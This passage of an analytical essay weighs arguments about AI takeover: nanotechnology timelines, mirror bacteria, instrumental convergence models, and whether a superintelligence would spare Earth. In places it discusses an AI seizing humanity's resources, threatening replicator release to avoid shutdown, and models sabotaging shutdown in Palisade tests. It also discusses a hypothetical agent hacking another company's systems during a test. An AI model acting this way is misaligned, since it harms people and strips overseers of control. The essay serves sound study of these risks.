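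Only one experimental team took part, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. His group started on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurred images of the surface. Without a clear image, they could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. Part of the trouble was that a damaged probe tip is harder to repair when working on diamond. On silicon, researchers can press the tip into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, nobody in the collaboration ever placed carbon atoms on diamond.

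The collaboration hoped to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Earlier forecasts were less accurate. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive no later than 2010. In 2023 titotal guessed that it would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happened at all. Moriarty noted that scanning probes, the fine needles that image and move single atoms, had not yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure.

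This record is discouraging, but it comes from a very small effort. One laboratory gave up after ten months of work on a diamond surface. That shows diamond is difficult, but we still don't know what a large programme could do or whether another material would be easier.

Work on placing atoms has continued, mostly for other purposes. In 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, reported in *Nature* an 11-qubit quantum processor built around clusters of phosphorus atoms that its researchers positioned in silicon. The same year, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Canada described a way to reverse the usual microscope arrangement, so that specially made molecules on a silicon surface image the probe's tip and can pull hydrogen atoms off it in a controlled reaction. This deals with part of Moriarty's problem, because the operator can see what shape the tip is in. Both results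 are advances in atomic precision, but they depend on large laboratory instruments and skilled people, and neither is a machine that makes its own parts.

### What a superintelligence might change

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think that such an AI could overcome these obstacles quickly. Their argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, starts with algae, which are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Algae can double in number in less than a day, and each cell contains ribosomes, which will build almost any protein from the right instructions.

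Those who think advanced AI would make runaway replicators more likely see biology as a lower bound on what is possible, because a designer who could plan ahead could avoid two of its limits. First, evolution works in small steps, so it rarely reaches a design that requires several new parts together. If five genes each occur in 10% of a population, all five come together by chance in only one organism in 100,000. Second, the forces that hold proteins in their folded shapes are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

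Algae, like bacteria, show that a microscopic replicator can live in the open, but they don't show that it can build whatever its designer likes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that ribosomes can make other materials, such as bone, indirectly by producing proteins that assemble them. But bone is almost exactly the limit Smalley set when he wrote that chemistry in water could not make much more than "the meat and bone of biology".

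They also cite Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the books in the world would fit in a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. They say modern memory cards come within three orders of magnitude of that storage density. By their own figures, a card stores a fifty-seventh of the information in about 110 times the volume, so it is roughly 6,000 times less dense, which is closer to four orders of magnitude than three. Feynman was still right about what physics allows. But the forecasters who expected nanofactories by 2010 or 2015 also reasoned from physics, which gave them no reliable way to predict dates.

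The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a human. They accept that this would not make research 10,000 times faster, and explain why in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on If Anyone Builds It. If a shopping trip takes two hours of riding and one hour in the shop, a car ten times faster than the horse only cuts it from three hours to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

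The same sum applies to a research programme. If it would take people T years, and a share p of that time goes on physical work that the AI cannot hurry, then an AI that thinks k times faster needs

T × (p + (1 − p)/k)

years. Take titotal's 60 years for T and 10,000 for k. If half the time is physical work, the AI needs 30 years. To finish in three years it would have to get the physical part down to about 5% of the original programme. Thinking even faster than that would make almost no difference.

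The dispute is about how far intelligence can reduce the need for experiments. If Anyone Builds It argues that a smarter mind would learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. titotal doubts that theory could replace experiments. The equations that govern molecules are too hard to solve exactly, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Then someone has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. An AI that relied on human laboratories would work at human speed, and people would have to build an automated laboratory before it could use one.

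Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought the essay had tested the wrong case. In his reply to titotal, he asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years if they had an obedient country to do their laboratory work. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50%, which he called a wild guess, and the chance of a diamond-like one at 5%. titotal still answered no, arguing that some of the AIs would have goals of their own and betray the plan, and that some of the people would tell outsiders about it.

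They agreed on more than their argument suggests. Both thought it at least 95% likely that artificial replicators more capable than ordinary microbes are possible in principle, and both thought diamond an unlikely material for them. They mainly disagreed about how many AIs there would be, whether they would cooperate and whether they would have to work in secret, which are questions that chemistry can't settle. An AI that has to hide its laboratory is in a far weaker position than one that already controls a country, though the second would have less need of nanotechnology.

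Drexler has become more hopeful about AI. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, he makes the claim in the title but presents the article as "a heads-up, not headline news".

My reading would be too strong if it ruled out rapid progress.

The 60-year figure is a guess about how long human researchers would take in a small, poorly funded field, and better tools or more money could shorten that time even without superintelligence. But to finish in a few years, the AI would have to eliminate nearly all the slow physical work, and nobody has shown how it could.

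### Mirror bacteria

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection in the comments on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, writing that nobody needs diamond to make replicators that kill everything, because highly engineered bacteria might do it. Another replied that people who change the mechanism when the first one fails should become at least a little less confident in the conclusion. Both points are fair, but the change of mechanism matters because a biological replicator avoids most of the problems that stopped the Nanofactory Collaboration.

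Mirror bacteria are the closest biological counterpart to grey goo. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and carry their genes in right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of each of these molecules.

In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that nobody should build them. The molecules in such cells would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Living things recognise and attack microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so immune cells might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The body's enzymes usually have to cut up an invader's proteins before it can produce a strong antibody response, and mirror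 proteins resist those enzymes. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not multiply inside a mirror cell, and microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting one. The group feared lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans.

This would support premise G4, that nothing checks the replicators in time, in a way that no ordinary bacterium can. Premise G3 has less support, because most food in the living world also has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it could not digest a forest. It would have to live on simpler nutrients that have no handedness, and would probably grow more slowly than its natural relatives. The danger is therefore a disease that nothing controls, which could be catastrophic without turning the biosphere into bacteria.

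Not everyone accepts the response the warning called for. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a whole mirror organism remains a distant prospect and that fear of one should not stop useful work on mirror molecules, which could lead to long-lasting drugs. The *Science* paper also put a mirror bacterium at least a decade away, and it did not call for an end to all work on mirror molecules. The disagreement is mostly about which research should stop. Nobody can test the central claim about immunity directly without making the organism, so the evidence comes from individual mirror molecules and from what biologists know about immune systems.

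In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Such a moratorium is more likely to work than Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research, because it forbids one specific product with few uses that lack a safer alternative. But it would have to hold while AI makes biological design easier. The estimate of a decade assumed major technical advances, which AI might bring about sooner.

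### Would an AI want them out of control?

An AI that could build replicators would still need a reason to let them replicate uncontrollably. The reason Phoenix and Drexler gave for human engineers not to build free-living replicators also applies to an AI. Such a replicator has to carry equipment for moving, feeding and protecting itself, which takes matter and energy away from whatever the AI wants done. A fixed factory, or a replicator that follows instructions, would serve almost any goal better.

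Uncontrolled replicators could also compete with the AI for energy and materials, and might damage the power stations and data centres it ran on. If they mutated, selection would favour those that copied themselves fastest, whatever the AI had designed them to do. A careful designer could make this very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that evolution relies on weak proteins partly because a small change to a tightly bonded structure seldom produces anything useful, which would also make a diamond-like machine bad at evolving. But an AI that took such care would be keeping its replicators under control.

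In Yudkowsky's scenario, as titotal quotes it, an AI makes "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and "strike on a timer". These machines are a weapon that stays under the AI's control rather than runaway replicators.

An advanced AI could still cause runaway replication in some cases. It might follow the orders of a person who wants destruction for its own sake, or have a goal that almost any kind of copy would satisfy. It might threaten to release replicators if people tried to shut it down, and the threat could lead to an actual release. It might also make a mistake, even if it is better than humans at design. None of these cases follows from the ordinary reasons an AI would have for acquiring resources.

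An AI with those ordinary reasons would want energy and matter in a form it could use, and covering the planet in useless replicators would waste both. It could expand using machines it controlled, and these would not have to be microscopic. Robots, mines and chip plants would be enough if they could build more of themselves. People could lose their land and energy to such an industry even if no replicators escaped control.

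## Why would an AI take resources that humans need?

An AI with almost any long-term goal could use more energy, matter and computing power, and people already occupy or use much of the most accessible supply. Whether it would take these resources from people depends on how much it cares about them and what it would have to give up or risk. The argument that it would do so has supported weaker conclusions when stated precisely than when stated informally. The argument is strongest for an AI with a good chance of gaining overwhelming power.

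### Why most goals need resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He described several "drives", tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. A system that pursues a goal has reason to improve itself, because a better version would achieve more. It has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a later version with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one. It also has reason to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

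Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. He argued that some things would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them (quoted in Thorstad, 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). He also held that intelligence does not determine goals. A brilliant AI might want only to calculate digits of pi, but calculating more digits requires more computing power, which requires chips and electricity.

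An AI with a modest goal might still consume a lot of resources. If someone asks it for exactly 32 paperclips, it can never be completely sure that it has made them correctly, so it could keep using resources to check as long as doing so has no downside. In practice there is a downside, and Bostrom accepted that gathering more resources might not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or that faces rivals of similar power.

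### A model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) present a mathematical version of the argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions require resources, such as energy or tools, and some produce them. The agent adds up the value it places on the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there directly changes this total, so its actions there matter to it only for their effects on other regions.

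Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Every one of its best plans will take resources from that region if three conditions hold:

- The agent can get resources there without any permanent cost. Building solar panels is an example, because they use energy at first but later pay it back.
- Taking the resources does not use up anything the agent needs for its plans elsewhere.
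- The resources allow it to do better elsewhere than it could without them.

If the agent cares somewhat about the region, the same conclusion follows as long as

V(with) > V(without) + Δ

Here V is the value the agent can achieve outside the region, with or without the region's resources, and Δ is the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst possible states. An agent that cares a little about the region will therefore still take its resources if they are useful enough elsewhere.

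A toy world called the Bit Universe makes this easy to calculate. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burned. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit for good, while switching a bit between 0 and 1 costs one unit. Suppose the agent has no energy to begin with, its own region holds four 0s, and the human region holds four 1s. The agent gets one point for each 1 in its own region. Left to its own region, it can burn two bits and use the energy to switch the other two, which gives it two points. With energy from the human region it can do better:

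| Plan | Agent's region at the end | Human region at the end | Points if human 1s count for nothing | Points if each human 1 counts for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human region alone | Two 1s | Four 1s | 2 | 4.4 |
| Burn two human bits | Three 1s | Two 1s | 3 | 4.2 |
| Burn all four human bits | Four 1s | No 1s | 4 | 4 |

The indifferent agent burns everything in the human region, while an agent that values each human 1 at 0.6 burns none of it. The dividing line is 0.5, because the agent has to burn two human bits for each extra 1 of its own. The formula gives the same answer, since 4 > 2 + 4w only when w, the value of each human 1, is below 0.5.

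Resistance changes the result only if it uses up enough of the energy. If human defences used up two of the four units, the indifferent agent would still attack, because the other two would raise its score from 2 to 3. If they used up all four, the agent would gain nothing by attacking.

Even an agent that cares about the region where humans live may not protect it. Suppose people like to keep their bits in the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0. An agent that values each 1 in that region at 0.6 and each 0 at nothing would spare the 1s but burn both 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent whose values differ from ours is unlikely to leave us satisfied, whether or not it cares what happens where we live.

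The general result is weaker than the toy example suggests. It shows that the best plan takes something from the region, not that it takes everything. It also covers any action that brings in new resources, including a purchase. The model's agent trades as long as trade yields more than force. The result therefore supports premise R2, that more resources would help, but leaves open premise R5, that taking them is better than paying.

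The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on. Its mind does not run on a computer in the human region, so destroying that region cannot switch the agent off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this limitation and note that someone could add a rule under which the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. If such a rule covered the power grid and the chip plants, the best plan would keep them running until the agent had replacements. The dependence argument is compatible with the mathematics, but the basic model does not include dependence.

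By Freitas's figures, living matter on Earth holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land. Solar panels that captured a fifth of that light would collect the same amount in 50 days. An AI would therefore have much more reason to want the land people live on than the atoms in their bodies, which Yudkowsky warned it could use for something else.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

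Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try for it because it would take time he would rather use for other things, and he would probably fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

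Gallow tests the general claim by assuming that we know nothing about an AI's desires and treating them as a random draw. The AI is equally likely to want any outcome, and we cannot infer how much it likes one outcome from how much it likes another. Under these assumptions, for any two options A and B, the AI is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, even if A gives it a great deal of power.

With three or more options, some become more likely than others to be the best choice. The expected value of an uncertain option is an average over its possible outcomes, so good and bad outcomes tend to offset each other. If desires follow a bell curve, the value of an option with four equally likely outcomes varies half as much as the value of an option with one certain outcome. The uncertain option is therefore less often the best or worst choice. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the AI chooses the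 option that leaves least to chance 38% of the time and the other two 33% and 29% of the time.

Gallow found two other tendencies, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards options that allow more choices later. He found none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. In a later exchange, a reader suggested that most random desires would favour gaining power early and using it afterwards. Gallow replied that such a plan opens up more choices, which his results favour, but leaves more to chance, which they disfavour, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger. He said that objections should focus on how he assigned probabilities to desires.

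The weak point in Gallow's result is that he draws desires at random, and most of the desires in that draw would have no pattern. An AI might love a world with 1,000 paperclips, hate one with 1,001 and love one with 1,002. Goals that people train into a machine are likely to be more orderly, so that similar outcomes have similar values and more of some product is usually better. Energy and materials help with many such goals. But training could also produce a goal that includes concern for people, so this reply weakens Gallow's result without restoring the original conclusion.

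His mathematics is not very reassuring, even if we accept his assumptions. He proves that if an AI has n options, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one it chooses. If there are three options and one is to seize what humans have, the chance that the AI chooses it is at least 25%. With ten options, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2%. How worried we should be then depends partly on how finely we divide the options, and assuming that the AI's desires are random doesn't settle how to divide them.

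Thorstad also argues that even if many agents would pursue power, catastrophe requires them to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Power can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing that far. Thorstad would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI would have to care so little about people that it would accept their permanent loss of power to achieve its goal. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends mostly on premise R1, that the AI's goal gives human survival little or no weight.

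Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this, it refused and explained why. His test shows that designers no longer have to reduce a goal to one crude formula that ignores everything else. But the test is weak evidence of how an AI would behave, because a model that describes the right action in a conversation may not take it when a task rewards something else.

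### When power is the better choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. A rational agent with random goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If it extends the range of results in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

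Surviving usually leaves an agent no worse off, whatever its goal, because it can do nothing and get roughly the result it would have got by being dead. Money, energy and computing power come close to meeting the same standard, because they help with almost any goal.

But most real choices involve giving something up, and then the argument can fail to predict anything. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. Another kind lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first, because it is then certain to be happy, whereas the second gives it a 5/6 chance. A demanding agent that wants only one of the four prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.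 Neither kind of power is greater for every agent, so we cannot predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

Absolute power is different because an agent that can bring about any outcome it chooses can get whatever it most wants, so no rational agent would rank another situation higher. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict behaviour best if AIs have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and worst if they face many powerful rivals, which makes trying for power risky. Even with a good chance, an AI might not try if it already expected an excellent result or if the attempt would require too great a sacrifice.

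His result ties the AI's motive to its ability. Premise R4, that the AI can overcome human resistance, affects whether taking things is worthwhile, though it is usually treated as a separate requirement. An AI may therefore behave peacefully while it is weak for reasons that disappear when it becomes strong.

Tarsney adds that one agent's power does not always reduce another's. If a group is ordering a pizza and everyone would accept any topping that someone else suggested, each person has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way, as when they compete for resources. For example, if one party wants to cover a field with crops and another wants to cover it with solar panels, they cannot both do so.

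### Would an AI fear what it built?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) argues that an AI could have a self-interested reason to hold back from seeking power. He considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, using an economic model in which the strong can take things from the weak. The AI must use resources to become strong. If it improves itself by writing a new AI that specialises in gaining power, the new AI will be stronger than its maker and could take its maker's resources.

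The maker then has the same problem that people have with a superintelligence. It cannot be sure of controlling a new AI more powerful than itself, and that AI might take the resources the maker wanted for paperclips. Gans concludes that the maker may therefore refuse to develop that power at all, in which case people would not need to restrain it.

Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, explains that this restraint holds only if an AI has to rewrite itself to improve. It disappears if the AI can become more powerful without doing so, or can solve the control problem with complete confidence. The AI might run on more computers, earn money or persuade people to act for it, none of which requires a new mind with power over the old one. The restraint is likely to be strongest in an AI that can see the danger of rewriting itself but can't remove it.

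People know about the control problem and are building more capable AI anyway, partly because they fear that someone else will do it first. An AI with rivals might make the same choice. Gans thought the greater danger was that a person would deliberately give an AI the goal of acquiring power. His argument is a good reason to doubt that every AI would try to make itself stronger, but it gives little reassurance about an AI that is already strong enough to take what people have.

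### Trading or staying away

Some writers expect advanced AI to cooperate with people or avoid them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to several of them, including Mark Waser, who argued that intelligent systems will become ethical because cooperation and trade also help with most goals. J. Storrs Hall similarly expected AIs to behave well to gain from trade. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone.

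Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an AI would trade with people while trade is the easiest way to get what humans have. They think this is a reasonable expectation as long as the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But if the AI could gain far more by rearranging the planet, and people could not stop it, it would do so unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

They argue, against Tipler, that nearby resources still have value even when there are plenty elsewhere. An AI that could build solar panels among the asteroids might still want those it could build on Earth. Anyone who expects it to leave people alone has to show that taking Earth's resources would not be worth the effort, or at least that the AI would lose little enough by sparing humans to accept the loss. They find the first claim hard to believe, because humans have extracted a surplus from the Earth so easily.

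That comparison leaves out the effort of overcoming eight billion people who want to stay. It also leaves out what else an AI could do with the same machines, though their second condition allows for this. If the machines could collect more energy in space than by fighting for farmland, a sensible agent would send them into space first. But that might hold only until it had built enough machines to do both.

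*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI, raises the broader objection that seeking power is not inherent to intelligence. On this view, power helps only in certain contexts and under certain pressures, and an agent whose goal was stability might be better off without it. This is plausible if nothing threatens the agent. But if anything could upset that stability, the agent would have a use for energy, defences and spare parts.

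### What current systems do

The clearest cases of machines gathering too much come from small experiments, and Thorstad describes two. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In the other, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant. In new surroundings, it kept cutting as fast as it could and destroyed the forest.

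The key collector comes surprisingly close to open-ended accumulation, because it kept gathering keys long after they had stopped being useful. But it gathered them because training had given it the wrong goal. Under the instrumental argument, an agent will gather resources whatever its goal is, because it works out that they would help. Thorstad says that no known error of this kind comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems.

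Suppose a more capable agent, while taking a test, broke into another company's computers to raise its score. That would support a limited version of the resource argument, since the agent would be using the company's systems as a means to its goal, much as the agent in the Bit Universe uses the human region.

If an AI takes access because it helps with a test, that would be weaker evidence that AIs will accumulate resources without limit. The test's rewards may be enough to explain what the AI did, without supposing that it wanted power for later use. Its reason for taking more would end when the test did.

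The evidence would be stronger if an agent kept acquiring computing power, money or access it had no present use for, especially if doing so slowed its work. It would be stronger still if agents with many unrelated goals did the same, because the argument is about what different goals have in common. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* cites 2025 work from Palisade Research in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but those tests concern staying switched on and don't show accumulation either.

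The difference between the two kinds of evidence may shrink as people give agents longer tasks. An agent that has to pass a test needs only what will help it pass, but one that has to maximize a company's profits over ten years could use almost any amount of money, electricity and computing power, even if none of these was a goal in itself.

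## Would an AI leave humans alone if that cost it little?

An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because in the long run doing so would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could reach, but one that cared nothing for them would have no reason to give up even that much. The sacrifice would also be much larger at the start, while Earth is the AI's only base, because keeping the planet habitable would limit its industry. An AI with rivals might feel unable to accept the resulting delay.

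### Earth's share of the sunlight

The hopeful argument is that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so a superintelligence could take nearly all the Sun's energy, along with the asteroids and the other planets, and still leave Earth as it is. Yudkowsky often hears this argument from people who want AI developed as fast as possible, and he answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

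Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R. At Earth's distance d, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², so the share that Earth intercepts is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, it would lose that share of its income by leaving a gap for Earth.

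Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of his wealth, and Arnault would not send the money. He could afford it, and he would spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted the biscuit. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault's spending depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on how rich he is.

The size of the solar system therefore does not protect people by itself. Yudkowsky adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, though the figure leaves out the energy lost in growing food. An AI that wanted people to live could spare the energy they need even in a much smaller solar system.

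The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a stranger who asks Arnault for $77 wants a gift, whereas people on Earth would be asking to keep the sunlight they already have. Many people who would refuse to give a stranger $77 would also refuse to steal $77 from one. But this difference matters only to an AI that has some regard for people's lives or property.

Yudkowsky and Soares later argued, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* from *If Anyone Builds It*, that leaving the gap would require more than giving up the light that passes through it. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the gap would have to keep moving through them to stay in line with the planet. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which could overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Both problems would require extra engineering, but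 nothing suggests that it would be a large amount for a builder on that scale.

### Soares's answer

In *But why would the AI kill us* (2023), Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people could use both the Sun and the Earth. He says it would also take the energy in living things as long as this exceeded the energy needed to collect it.

An AI could also kill people without attacking them directly. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once a Dyson sphere captures the sunlight. It might not freeze, because collectors inside Earth's orbit would have to radiate as much energy as they absorbed, and Earth might receive about as much heat as before, in the form of infrared light. But plants cannot grow on infrared light, so people would starve in either case unless they had another source of food.

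Soares's best argument, which does not depend on Earth's resources, is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about advanced AI for many years, disagreed in the comments. He argued that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

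Shulman is probably right about an AI that already controls the world's chip plants and data centres, since people without computers could not build a rival AI. His answer works less well for an AI that is still taking control, because it might have few guards to spare when people could do it the most harm.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humanity could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. If so, even a tiny preference about people, for or against, would matter more than the extra resources.

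Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more to preserve the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He saw many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilization that made it, and doubted that anyone could be confident it would not. Shulman agreed with almost all of this.

Soares accepted that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expected it to replace real people with a version it liked better. He and Yudkowsky expand on this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They write that people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to change us. It might also decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a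 paradise for nematode worms, or grant every human wish until somebody wished for everyone to die.

These examples give good reason to doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would give them a life they wanted. They are a weaker argument that humanity would go extinct, because people survive in several of them and Christiano was defending only survival. He also thought that an AI's preferences could work against people, for example if it wanted Earth in particular as a giant data centre or simply disliked humans.

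An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive in case somebody else cared about them. It might meet aliens who would pay for living humans or would refuse to deal with an AI that had killed its makers. Some writers also rely on "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can work out what the other would do. In Christiano's version, a distant civilization runs simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and it rewards those that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

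Soares said that one form of this reasoning had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected more specifically that buyers might want different things. Some might prefer a perfect stored copy of humanity to people who had spent a million years in a shelter. A stored copy would also appeal to more kinds of buyer, since its owner could revive the people later, so an AI that wanted to keep its options open might digitize everyone and switch them off. I would not count on the whole argument, because it depends on buyers and nobody has any evidence that they exist.

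### How much industry can a habitable Earth hold?

The sunlight figure applies to an AI that can already collect the Sun's energy. A new AI would have only Earth's resources, and Christiano thought people were more likely to die from the by-products of rapid industrial growth than from a Dyson sphere. Waste heat is one unavoidable by-product, since machines turn almost all the energy they use into heat, so ordinary industry faces the same limit that slowed Freitas's replicators.

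Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, start from world energy use of 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours a year. That is an average of roughly 20 terawatts (TW), or 0.04 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Their formula for the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average temperature, about 288 kelvins, and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.3.

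Suppose that all the energy comes from nuclear or other fuels, that all of it turns into heat, and that nothing else about the climate changes. Each doubling of power use then doubles Q:

| Doublings from today | Power use | Waste heat per square metre | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 640 TW | 1.3 W | 0.4°C |
| 8 | 5,100 TW | 10 W | 3°C |
| 9 | 10,000 TW | 20 W | 6°C |
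| 10 | 20,000 TW | 41 W | 12°C |

So eight or nine doublings would warm the planet by several degrees. Fewer may be enough, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists expect about 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre. If waste heat had the same effect per watt, seven doublings of it would warm the planet by about 4°C.

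How soon this happens depends on the rate of growth. At 1% a year, eight doublings take about 550 years. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. But this in effect applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and at 15% a year it would need about 28 years to match the current total. However, as *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points out, the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it got that hot.

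Factories that robots build and run could grow much faster. *The industrial explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. If such an industry doubled its power use every year from today's world total, it would reach the 3°C limit in eight years.

Solar power would not remove the limit. Panels use energy that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, but they are dark, so they also absorb light that Earth would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, panels that reflect 10% of the light and turn 20% of it into electricity add as much heat as they supply in power. Panels twice as efficient add half as much heat per unit of power. Generating 5,100 TW at 20% efficiency would also require covering at least 15% of the Earth's surface with panels, an area equal to about half of all its land.

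By the same formula, the average surface temperature reaches 100°C at around 220,000 TW. An AI that kept warming to 3°C could use only about 2% of that power. Giving up the other 98% is a much larger sacrifice than half a billionth of its income. Even an AI indifferent to humans would need to keep its machines cool, but Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could boil the oceans as a coolant. Boiling them away would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, or more than 500 years at 220,000 TW, so an AI in a hurry could use even more power for a while.

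### What a delay would cost

An AI at the 3°C limit could keep growing by moving its industry into space, but the move would delay it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, guessed in the comments on his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that sparing the Earth would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. He gave no detailed calculation. The oceans would help keep the delay short, since they would take years to warm by several degrees, and an AI could exceed the limit briefly without much harm.

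Delaying expansion by a year puts very little of the universe out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Because the universe is expanding, that boundary moves about one light-year closer with each year of delay, so the volume within reach shrinks by about 3 / (16.5 × 10⁹), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, per year. A month's delay loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the volume, which is within Christiano's range. Three years' delay loses about half a billionth, by coincidence nearly the same as Earth's share of the sunlight.

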